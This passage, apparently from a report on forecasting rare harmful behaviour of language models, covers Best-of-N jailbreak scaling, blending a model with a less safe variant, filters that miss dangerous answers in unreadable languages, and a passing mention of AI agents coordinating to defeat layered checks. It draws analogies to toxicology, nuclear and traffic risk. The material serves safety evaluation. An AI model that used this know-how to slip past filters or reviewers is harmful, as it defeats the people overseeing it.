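Schwarzer and Niekum identified chance as one source of the errors. The ranking formula treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but that query may be a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-5,000 event. On the logarithmic scale, the top queries are on average rarer than the formula implies. The fitted score therefore rises too fast with *n*, and forecasts from ten points tend to be too high. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

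Curvature is another source of error and can push the forecast in either direction. The most dangerous source is a type of query that is missing from the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusually effective jailbreak. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries and could lie on a perfect line without revealing anything about the jailbreak. This can happen even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

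Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. They used 85,601 prompts that the data set marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The eleven open models they tested came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, and the error showed no clear trend with model size.

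These factors overstate the problem somewhat, because they come from the least favourable deployment size for each model. The forecasts also used only 44 test prompts, fewer than half as many as Jones and colleagues used in their smallest tests, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm. Still, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which is the error that would lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Jones and colleagues had found mostly overestimates, but a single model generated their queries on request. Real prompts are more varied, so a small test is more likely to miss a dangerous type.

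On some other measures taken from WildChat, including the length of replies and an automatic toxicity rating, the forecasts were too high on average. The scores seemed to approach a ceiling, while the fitted line kept rising. The direction of the error could also change with the size of the test. When deployment was ten times the size of the test, the average forecast for the probability of harmful words was too low from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and clearly too high from 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

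Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its riskiest scores fall on a line. In an artificial game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempt on the WildChat prompts ruined the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error on those prompts by a factor of 3.2. They also warn that training a model on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of danger, since the model may learn to misbehave in ways the score does not capture.

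### Many attempts at the same query

The forecasts so far concern new queries. An attacker can also repeat a request, so evaluators may want to know what share of a fixed set of harmful requests will succeed at least once in *k* attempts. This forecast depends on the requests with the lowest elicitation probabilities, because those are the ones that still have not succeeded after many attempts, whereas the Gumbel line depends on the queries with the highest.

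Brown and colleagues (2024) studied repeated attempts at mathematical problems, and Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied Best-of-N jailbreaking, which repeats a jailbreak with small random changes to the prompt. Both groups found that the share of problems or requests with no successful attempt fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is surprising, because the chance that all *k* attempts fail on a single query with elicitation probability *p* is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially, faster than any power of *k*. They confirmed with the original data that failure rates on individual queries fell exponentially.

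The power law comes from averaging over queries with different elicitation probabilities *p*. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of queries that never elicit the behavior in *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over that range, which is exactly 1/(*k* + 1). That share is about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. A query with *p* = 10% has only about a 1-in-38,000 chance of not eliciting the behavior in 100 attempts, so nearly all the remaining queries have a much lower *p*. As the number of attempts grows, queries with ever lower *p* determine how fast the remaining share falls.

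Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. If the density of elicitation probabilities near zero is approximately *Cp*^(*b* − 1), then for large *k* the share of queries that resist is approximately

*C*Γ(*b*)*k*^(−*b*)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for any given *b*. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the results implies this kind of density near zero. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had earlier obtained a power law by assuming that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same general result by another route.

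The power law disappears when very few queries have probabilities near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if the density vanishes fast enough near zero, the resisting share falls faster than any power of *k*. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Hughes and colleagues had jailbroken it on every request in their set, so it had no group of very resistant requests to slow the rise in the success rate.

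### Predicting many attempts from few

The usual way to extrapolate is to plot success rates for small numbers of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies four problems with this method. The points on the plot all come from the same samples, so they are not independent. Some points are much more precise than others, but an ordinary fit weights them equally. The data may not follow a power law, and even if they do, they may follow it only after many attempts.

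The last problem can produce large errors. Suppose the share of queries that resist *k* attempts is 0.9/*k* + 0.05/*k*^0.2. The first term is larger throughout the first ten attempts. A straight line on log-log axes through the results for one and ten attempts predicts that 0.025% of queries will resist 10,000 attempts. But at 10,000 attempts the second term is much larger than the first, and the true share is 0.8%, about 30 times the prediction.

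Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution to the queries' elicitation probabilities and use it to calculate the results of further attempts. On artificial data with a known power law, their estimate of the exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line fit. Kazdan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, later found that its way of grouping the data put too much weight on very low probabilities. They fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts for each query. They also sample more often from the queries with the fewest successes so far, because the result after many attempts depends mostly on those queries. Their estimates matched or beat the earlier methods on all the models and sampling budgets they tried, but on real data they could not separate the benefit of the new sampling plan from that of the better fit.

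Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied a similar method to jailbreaks. They measure the success rate after *n* attempts, fit a Beta distribution to find the exponent α, and predict that the share of requests that still resist will shrink by a factor of (*n*/*N*)^α after *N* attempts. If 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the resisting share falls from 30% to 12% at 1,000 attempts, and the success rate rises to 88%. In their tests, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The introduction to the paper gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

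They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. Evaluators who compare attacks on a single attempt may therefore prepare for the wrong one.

An extrapolation distance of ten is short, and later studies cast doubt on the Beta distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports success rates with two separate peaks. Some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many others never succeeded in 100 tries. No single Beta distribution fitted this pattern, so the researchers added a group of requests with a probability of exactly zero.

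Evaluators can't tell from a hundred attempts per request whether such a group exists. The jailbreak data that Schaeffer and colleagues used covers 159 requests. Suppose that 80% of them succeed easily. The other 32 might all have no chance of success, or they might all have a one in 10,000 chance per attempt. In the second case, 100 attempts at each of the 32 would have a 73% chance of producing no successes, so the two cases would usually look identical. After 10,000 attempts at each, the share of requests that had succeeded at least once would be 80% in the first case and about 93% in the second. Evaluators could tell the cases apart by making many more attempts at those 32 requests, but not by fitting a better curve to the existing data.

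*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law. An earlier study had reported that the power law gives way to an exponential after enough attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* attributes this apparent change to the limited size of the data sets. A finite set has a hardest request. If that request has any chance of success, it eventually becomes the only one left, and the curve then follows that request's exponential. Real users keep bringing new requests, so a forecast based on the end of such a curve would make the model look more uniformly vulnerable than it is.

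All of these methods assume that each attempt at a request has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues note that this assumption excludes attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's earlier replies. Such an attacker may succeed in a few dozen attempts when a forecast based on independent attempts predicts thousands.

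## How much does the answer depend on assuming a straight line or a threshold?

The forecasts in the previous section extrapolate from ordinary queries to rarer and riskier ones. Toxicologists and reliability engineers usually extrapolate from high to low *stress* instead, where stress is something like the dose of a chemical or the temperature of a component. They raise the stress until failures become common, measure the failure rate at several levels, fit a curve, and read off the rate at the low level that occurs in use. Curves that agree at the measured levels can differ by a factor of hundreds at that low level.

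### Three curves through the same results

Suppose a system fails in 10% of trials at stress 10 and in 1% at stress 1, and evaluators want the rate at stress 0.001. The simplest method is *linear extrapolation*, which assumes that risk is proportional to stress all the way down to zero. Each unit of stress then adds one percentage point, so the estimated rate at stress 0.001 is 1 in 100,000.

A log-probit curve assumes that each individual fails when the stress exceeds its own tolerance. It also assumes that the logarithms of these tolerances follow a normal distribution, in which 10% of values lie at least 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and 1% at least 2.33 below. If a tenfold drop in stress cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%, each tenfold drop moves the stress 1.04 standard deviations further into the tail. After three more drops, the stress is 5.46 standard deviations below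 the mean, where the failure rate is about 2 in 100 million.

*Threshold extrapolation* assumes that risk is zero below some level of stress. For example, a curve could stay at zero up to stress 0.5, climb to 1% at stress 1, and follow the straight line from there.

| Stress | Straight line | Log-probit | Threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 0 |
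| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100 million | 0 |

More testing between the two measured points would do little to show which curve is right. At stress 3, the straight line gives 3.0% and the log-probit curve 3.4%, and evaluators would need roughly 16,000 trials to have a good chance of telling them apart. The curves differ more in proportion at lower stresses, but failures are rarer there. In 10,000 trials at stress 0.1, the straight line predicts ten failures and the log-probit curve about four.

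A straight line can also look like a threshold on a graph. If stress is plotted on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through zero looks flat for many tenfold steps and then rises steeply.

### Mechanisms behind the curves

If the data fit several curves, evaluators need some other reason to prefer one. For cancer, the classic argument for a straight line is that a single damaged DNA molecule might be enough to start a tumour. Idahosa-Taylor (2012), in *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships*, a review for the UK Food Standards Agency, describes the resulting one-hit model. If the expected number of hits is λ times the dose *d*, the chance of at least one is

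1 − e^(−λ*d*)

This has the same form as the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries, with the dose in place of the number of queries. At low doses it is very nearly λ*d*, a straight line.

The multistage model assumes that a cell must pass through several changes before it becomes cancerous, and that the chemical can speed up each of them:

1 − e^(−(λ₀ + λ₁*d* + λ₂*d*² + …))

Here λ₀ represents cancers that would occur without the chemical. If λ₁ is above zero, the added risk at low doses follows a straight line. If λ₁ is zero and the *d*² term dominates, cutting the dose tenfold cuts the added risk a hundredfold.

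A straight line can also result from background stress. Suppose a background stress of 0.1 is always present in the earlier example, so experimenters who apply 1 and 10 units are really testing at 1.1 and 10.1. If they fit a log-probit curve to those values, an extra 0.001 adds about 5 failures in a million, which is half the linear estimate and about 200 times the log-probit estimate without a background. This happens because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and the background puts the starting point where the curve is already rising.

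This argument works only if the new stress acts through the same process as the background. Idahosa-Taylor warns that it may not, that the opposite assumption is hard to verify, and that the choice between the two can change the risk estimate enormously.

### Liver and bladder tumours in the ED01 study

In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research tried to measure the shape of the curve at unusually low risks. It fed about 24,000 mice 2-acetylaminofluorene (2-AAF), a chemical that causes liver and bladder tumours. The study's name, ED01, refers to the dose that produces an effect in 1% of animals. Even this study was far too small to observe the risks regulators care about. If all 24,000 mice had received the same dose and none had developed a tumour, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1 in 8,000.

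Liver tumours increased roughly in proportion to the dose, but bladder tumours did not. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) summarises the explanation of S. M. Cohen, who had studied the mechanism. The liver converts 2-AAF into a reactive substance that damages DNA. 2-AAF does not make liver cells divide faster, and cells that have already taken the first step towards cancer apparently do not process it. It therefore contributes only to that first step, and tumours increase in line with the DNA damage.

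In the bladder, DNA damage also appeared to rise in a straight line, and it occurred at concentrations in food as low as 5 parts per million. But tumours there also seemed to require faster cell division, which occurred only above 60 parts per million. An experimenter who measured only DNA damage would have predicted a straight-line rise in tumours in both organs.

The bladder results do not prove that lower doses are harmless. Some bladder cells divide without any chemical, and DNA damage in one of them might still lead to a tumour. Wiltse (2000) notes that experiments can rarely distinguish a true threshold from a curve that merely falls steeply. The shape of the fitted curve did not show which was present either, because Farmer, Kodell and colleagues (1980) fitted log-probit curves to both kinds of tumour, even though the mechanisms differed.

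Saccharin shows that a high dose can cause harm in a way that a low dose cannot. According to Cohen, it can make crystals form in male rats' urine, and the crystals irritate the bladder and make its cells divide faster. If the urine is acidic, the crystals do not form and the rats do not get tumours. Mice do not get them either, and Cohen presumed that humans would not at doses that are otherwise non-toxic. A straight line from the rat results to a person's daily intake would therefore estimate the risk of a process that probably does not occur in people.

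Evidence of this kind is scarce. Idahosa-Taylor searched for animal experiments on the low-dose effects of chemicals that damage DNA. The broadest search returned 3,717 papers, but the review found only 17 relevant papers, which covered ten chemicals.

### Defaults in cancer regulation

Regulators have to set limits without knowing the curve, and one option is to avoid extrapolating. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, declared a food additive unsafe if it caused cancer in people or animals, regardless of dose.

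Idahosa-Taylor recounts that Mantel and Bryan proposed a "virtually safe dose" as an alternative. They started from an upper confidence limit on the observed tumour rate and extended a log-probit curve down to a risk such as one in 100 million. They fixed the curve's slope at one standard deviation per tenfold change in dose. Slopes in real data were usually steeper, so this choice tended to overstate the risk at low doses. Critics objected that no known mechanism of cancer produces a log-probit curve.

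A straight line gives a much stricter limit than this curve. If 1% of animals develop tumours at a dose of 1, the risk falls to one in a million at a dose of 0.0037 with Mantel and Bryan's slope, but at 0.0001 with a straight line, which is 37 times lower. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came to use straight lines, with one extra cancer per million people over a 70-year lifetime as its benchmark.

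EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) separate what experiments can measure from what regulators have to assume. EPA fits the same kind of curve to the observed data whatever the mechanism, and uses it to find a *point of departure*, the dose where extrapolation begins. This is usually the lower 95% confidence limit on the dose that causes tumours in 10% of animals (Gold 2003). Without good evidence for a nonlinear response below that point, regulators draw a straight line from it to zero.

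Wiltse, writing about the draft guidelines, explains that regulators need experimental support for a nonlinear *mode of action*, the chain of biological events that leads to cancer. One example is a chemical that causes tumours only by disrupting a normal bodily process. Data that merely fit a bent curve are not enough. With experimental support, regulators can report a margin of exposure instead of a straight-line risk estimate. The margin is the point of departure divided by the dose that people receive.

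Suppose the point of departure is a dose of 8 units, which produces a 10% response, and people receive 0.001 units. A straight line from that point to zero gives a risk of 1.25 in 100,000, and the margin of exposure is 8,000. Regulators often treat margins above 10,000 as a low concern. On the same straight line, a margin of 10,000 corresponds to a risk of 1 in 100,000, but the margin alone does not determine the risk, which also depends on the shape of the curve.

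The straight line is a protective default rather than a best estimate. EPA can apply defaults when scientific information about a substance is missing, limited or poor, even if it doesn't believe the straight line is the most probable curve. An evaluator who considered the three curves in the first example equally likely could average them, which would give about 3 in a million, a third of the linear estimate.

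The difference matters when someone reuses the estimate. For example, a regulator who ranks many chemicals by their linear estimates may spend too much on those whose true curves fall fastest. The linear default avoids underestimating risk only if the true curve lies on or below the line.

### The linear no-threshold model for radiation

Radiation regulators call their version of the straight line the *linear no-threshold model*. It assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer, so spreading the same total dose over more people does not reduce the number of cancers. If a dose causes one extra case per thousand people, a thousandth of it causes one per million, and giving it to a thousand times as many people produces the same number of cases. If there were a threshold, spreading the dose thinly enough would prevent them all.

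Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that a long-standing safety principle rests on this model. Nuclear operators in the United States have had to stay below fixed dose limits and also keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). If every dose carries some risk, reducing a dose already below the limit still has a benefit.

Direct evidence about low doses of radiation is hard to obtain. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), David Brenner of Columbia University says that researchers are looking for a very small increase over a very large background. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.1 percentage points, a study would have to compare two groups of nearly 4 million people each, even if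 the groups differed only in radiation exposure.

Critics argue that the straight line overstates the risk. In *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient*, Devanney argues that cells constantly repair far more DNA damage from their own metabolism than natural radiation causes. He also cites people in Karunagappally, India, who live with high natural radiation and show no clear increase in cancer. This finding is evidence against the line only if the studies were large enough to detect the increase it predicts.

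His best evidence is an analysis of atomic bomb survivors, which found a statistically significant upward curve in cancer risk as dose increased. A straight line fitted to the high doses would then overestimate the risk at low ones, but an upward curve does not imply a threshold. Suppose the risk at dose 10 is 10%, with half coming from a term proportional to the dose and half from a term proportional to its square. At dose 0.001, the squared term is negligible and the risk is 5 in a million, half the linear estimate. If all the risk came from the squared term, the risk at that dose would be one in a billion. The analysis could not rule out a purely squared relationship in men, but that is weak evidence for one. The survivors also received their doses all at once, unlike most workers.

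In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The commission published its proposal in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the commission concluded that the evidence does not support the claim that radiation is categorically safe below some dose. It kept the linear model as the best available consensus, as it had after a review between 2015 and 2021, but proposed to drop ALARA.

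The commission thus accepted that small doses may carry some risk but decided to stop requiring operators to minimise them. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph speed limit that they must also go as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that without the rule, operators would lose the incentive to keep protecting workers and the public. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, McDermott (2026) reports that the basic dose limits would stay the same and that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. Public comment on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027.

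### Blending a model with a less safe one

Logit Path Extrapolation, the method with which Pernice and Aranguri beat importance sampling, applies the same kind of extrapolation to language models. The stress is the share of a less safe model in a blend. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a variant of it that refuses harmful requests much less often. At each token, the program combines the two models' logits:

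blended logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × variant logit

The blend is identical to the variant at α = 0 and to the original at α = 1. For each harmful prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and lower it in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half of them comply with the request.
2. Move back towards α = 1, sampling between 13 and 100 answers at each step, until a step produces no compliant answers.
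3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using only steps where the rate is below 50%.
4. Extend the line to α = 1 to estimate how often the original model complies.

Pernice and Aranguri present the straight line as an observation and warn that it may not hold in other settings. It follows mathematically in a simple case where the model chooses between two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer. The log odds of complying are the difference between the two logits. Blending takes a weighted average of the two models' differences, with weights set by α, so the log odds change linearly with α. If the variant complies 90% of the time and the original once in a million, each increase of 0.1 in α divides the odds by about 5. At α = 0.4, the blend complies 1.5% of the time, so there is about a 77% chance that at least one of 100 rollouts complies.

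With 100 rollouts per step in the fit, the whole procedure would take about 1,000 rollouts in this example, while direct sampling would need a million to expect one compliant answer. But the log of the compliance rate is slightly curved near 50%, even though the log odds are straight, so fitting a line to the exact rates between α = 0.15 and α = 0.4 would give about 4 in a million, four times too high. At α = 0.4, 100 rollouts would typically contain only one or two compliant answers, and chance variation in such small counts could change the estimate several-fold.

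Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on the ranking task described earlier, which was to pick out the refused prompts that would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. The prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded gets a higher estimate than one that never did. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

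Direct sampling needed up to 30 times as many rollouts to match the AUROC of Logit Path Extrapolation. But the AUROC would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too low. Pernice and Aranguri show the estimated and measured rates for some individual prompts, but give no average error. The experiment therefore supports using the method to decide which prompts to investigate first, but not using it to state how often the model will fail.

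False alarms could also distort the test, just as they could distort Angell and colleagues' count of harmful answers. If the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, wrongly flagged one refusal in 100,000, about 63% of the prompts that never truly succeeded would have been grouped with those that did.

A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post describes how the straight-line estimate could be too low. Suppose the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The variant often uses "numbskull" but almost never uses "buffoon". As α rises towards 1, "numbskull" becomes rarer along a straight line that ends at one in a million, and "buffoon" is too rare to appear in the samples. The estimate is therefore one in a million, but the true rate of insults is 11 in a million. Importance sampling has the same weakness when its substitute model almost never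 produces one kind of harm.

The reader suggests capping the ratio between the probability the blend gives each token and the probability the original model gives it. If the caps multiply to 1,000 over a whole answer and the blend fails 10% of the time, the original must fail at least once in 10,000 answers on average. Like importance sampling, this gives only a lower bound, and the bound weakens quickly as answers get longer. If the blend can double the probability of every token in a 100-token answer, the caps multiply to about 10^30.

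Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a related technique that exaggerates the differences between two versions of a model. The technique can help evaluators find rare behaviours but does not estimate their rates.

### What could count as a dose for an AI system?

Evaluators who use a blend know that the released model is at exactly α = 1 on the stress scale. For most other kinds of stress, they would also have to find out which levels occur in use.

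Conversation length is a promising candidate because operators can measure it in their logs. If each turn has the same small, independent chance of failure, the one-hit formula applies, and the risk in short conversations rises in proportion to their length. Other mechanisms would give other curves. For example, some products drop the oldest messages when a conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. If the dropped messages include the safety instructions, the resulting failures have a threshold that engineers can calculate.

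Pressure in a prompt, such as a strong incentive to cheat on a task, has no natural unit. Evaluators could rate it from 1 to 10, but nobody knows whether a 4 is twice as much pressure as a 2. A relationship that is straight on one rating scale may be curved on another, so calling it linear means little until evaluators can justify the scale. Extreme pressure may also cause failures that never occur in ordinary use, just as high doses of saccharin caused tumors in rats that ordinary doses would not.

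Training on harmful examples is another possible dose. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) measures how much of this training it takes for a model's compliance rate to reach a chosen level, because enough of it eventually breaks any small open model. This measure can show that one model is closer to failing than another, even when both pass ordinary tests. It does not give the failure rate of a released model that nobody has retrained. That model's dose is zero, and a straight line through zero would give every such model a failure rate of zero.

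The way language models choose tokens suggests a curve that can lie far above a straight line at low stress. If each unit of stress raises the logit of a harmful token by the same amount relative to the alternatives, the log odds of failure rise in a straight line, as they do in the two-token blend. A curve of this kind that passes through 10% at stress 10 and 1% at stress 1 gives a failure rate of 0.77% at stress 0.001, which is 770 times the linear estimate. The rate levels off because the model has some chance of failing even with no stress. Linear extrapolation would therefore not be a conservative default for such a model. Evaluators could detect the higher rate by running 1,000 trials at stress 0.1, where they should expect about eight failures instead of the one expected from a straight line.

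A true threshold is harder to justify for text. If a model samples from all possible tokens, each one has a nonzero probability. Some services discard the least likely tokens before sampling, so a harmful token can't appear until stress raises its probability above the cut-off. But the model may still produce the same harmful content in other words.

A threshold is easier to defend when ordinary software around the model enforces it. If a payment system rejects any transfer above $100 without a person's approval, then as long as that system works, an agent cannot make a larger transfer on its own, however much stress the model is under. The agent could still cause a larger loss by making many small transfers, so engineers would also have to cap the total.

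## Can counts of minor failures predict severe harms?

The extrapolations described so far estimate how often a known kind of failure occurs, but not how often it leads to something worse, such as an attack by someone who followed a model's instructions. Accident researchers have worked on this second question since the 1930s, at first by assuming that minor and major accidents occur in a fixed ratio.

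### Accident ratios

Herbert Heinrich published the best-known ratio of minor to major accidents in 1931, after studying accidents at around 1,500 organisations. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. The no-injury accidents damage equipment or materials and might have hurt someone. If the ratio held everywhere, a factory that recorded 3,000 no-injury accidents should expect about ten major injuries, even if none had happened yet.

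Later data contradict a constant ratio. The proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes vary widely in records of emergency department visits and medication errors, and they change systematically in British road accident data. One would expect this variation if some kinds of accident are much deadlier than others. Suppose an industry has 1,000 slips a year, of which one in 10,000 is fatal, and ten falls from height, of which one in ten is fatal. The expected number of deaths is 1.1 a year. If managers halve the number of slips, the total number of accidents falls by about half, and a fixed ratio would imply about half as many deaths. But the expected number of deaths falls by less than 5%, because nearly all of them come from falls from height.

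Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* describes a case of this mistake. In the late 1980s, a safety director at General Motors named Taubitz noticed that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. He had trouble convincing senior managers, who believed that reducing minor injuries to nearly zero would also eliminate deaths.

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents. At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, which examined all five of its US refineries. Izundu reported at the time that the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had greatly improved its record on personal injuries and had wrongly taken this as a sign that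 its process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks) was acceptable. Many personal injuries are prevented by measures such as handrails and gloves, which have no effect on the pressure in a tank.

A developer could make the same mistake with a language model. Training it to stop swearing might halve its bad outputs without changing the chance that it helps someone build a weapon. Counts of minor failures are more useful when the minor failure is an early stage of the severe one. In the example above, a drop in falls from height would have suggested a lower risk of severe harm.

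### Event trees

An *event tree* follows one hazard through its stages. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the first large-scale use of the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975. Analysts start with an initial failure, such as a loss of cooling water, and split the tree at each safety system according to whether that system works. The probability of reaching the worst outcome is the probability of the initial failure multiplied by the probability that each barrier then fails, given that everything before it has failed. (A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction, from the accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.)

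Suppose a model writes usable instructions for an attack in one of every 1,000 answers to a certain kind of request. A filter misses 1% of these dangerous answers, and a second check misses 1% of those that get past the filter. The probability that dangerous instructions reach the user is then

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million. Now suppose that 10% of the dangerous answers are in a language that neither check can read, and that the 1% miss rates apply only to the rest. The probability becomes

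0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01)

which is about one in 10,000, a thousand times higher. Even if only one dangerous answer in 1,000 were in such a language, the probability would be about 11 times the original estimate.

The error comes from assuming that the second check works as well on answers the first check missed as it does on others. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers make the same assumption of independence when they multiply the failure rates of redundant programs.

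Evaluators could test the two checks together. By the rule of three, if the checks caught all of 30,000 dangerous answers, evaluators could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than one in 10,000 gets past both. At one dangerous answer per 1,000 requests, collecting 30,000 would take 30 million requests, as many as testing the whole chain directly. The event tree saves work only if evaluators produce the dangerous answers deliberately and feed them straight to the checks. They would then need only 30,000 answers, but the result would depend on whether those include the kinds that would defeat both checks in real use.

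### Common causes in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when a single cause disables several components at once. Risk studies of nuclear plants have found that these failures are the main reason backup systems are unavailable when needed. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, covers three ways to model them.

The simplest is the *beta factor* model, which assumes that a share β of each component's failures also disables every similar component. If a pump fails on 1% of demands and β is 10%, two such pumps fail together about once in 1,000 demands, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. The 10% here is a share of each pump's own failures, whereas in the language example it was a share of all the dangerous answers the checks had to catch. Applying a β of 10% to the two checks would give an overall probability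 of about one in a million, a hundred times lower than in the language example. The phrase "10% common cause" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies what the 10% is a share of.

In the beta factor model, adding a third pump hardly helps, because every common cause disables all three. The *multiple Greek letter* model gives a lower estimate of how often all three fail by adding a second parameter, γ, for the share of common-cause failures that disable all three pumps. If γ is 50%, all three fail together about once in 2,000 demands. The *alpha factor* model instead uses the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on, which analysts can calculate from maintenance records.

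A single plant has too few such events to estimate these numbers well, so analysts combine average ratios from an industry database with the plant's own failure rates. AI developers have no comparable database. The standard models also assume the components in a group are identical, but a developer may use a filter, an account check and a human reviewer, which have different weaknesses. And a β estimated from accidental failures would not account for AI agents coordinating to get past several barriers.

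### From near-crashes to crashes

Road traffic offers a better chance to check predictions of severe harm, because minor and serious events are both common enough to count. Researchers have long estimated crashes by counting traffic conflicts, in which two vehicles come close to colliding, and multiplying by a fixed ratio. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains how extreme value theory avoids the fixed ratio. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) used the theory to study right-angle crashes at city intersections. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of zero is a collision, so they could estimate crashes without crash records by fitting an extreme value distribution to the shortest gaps and extending it to zero.

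*NsBM-GAT* (2025) describes two ways to select the extreme events. Researchers can take the most dangerous moment in each period of observation, or every event beyond a chosen threshold. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) takes the second approach, using the time until two vehicles would collide. The share of these conflicts that end in a crash is then

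(1 + ξ*d*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where *d* is the distance from the threshold to a collision, σ describes how widely the conflicts are spread, and ξ gives the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*d*/σ). The table shows the results for a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a σ of 0.3 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Type of tail | Share of conflicts that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fréchet | 1 in 58 |
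| 0 | Gumbel | 1 in 148 |
| −0.1 | Reverse Weibull | 1 in 1,024 |
| −0.2 | Reverse Weibull | 0 |

With 100 observed conflicts, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could not reliably distinguish neighbouring rows. The choice of threshold adds more uncertainty, because a loose threshold includes ordinary driving and a strict one leaves too few events to fit. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) therefore estimates the threshold from the data along with the other parameters.

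The method also assumes that behaviour changes smoothly all the way to the collision, which may not be true of human drivers. Alert drivers brake when a gap closes, so they have many near-crashes and few crashes, while a driver who has fallen asleep may crash without a near-crash first. A gap of zero also does not show how severe the crash was, since it could be a scrape at walking pace or a fatal collision.

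### From minor crashes to serious ones

Driverless cars provide a test of whether less severe crashes predict serious ones. By October 2023, cars operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.80 estimated for human drivers. It would have been reasonable then to guess that serious injuries were also down by about 85%.

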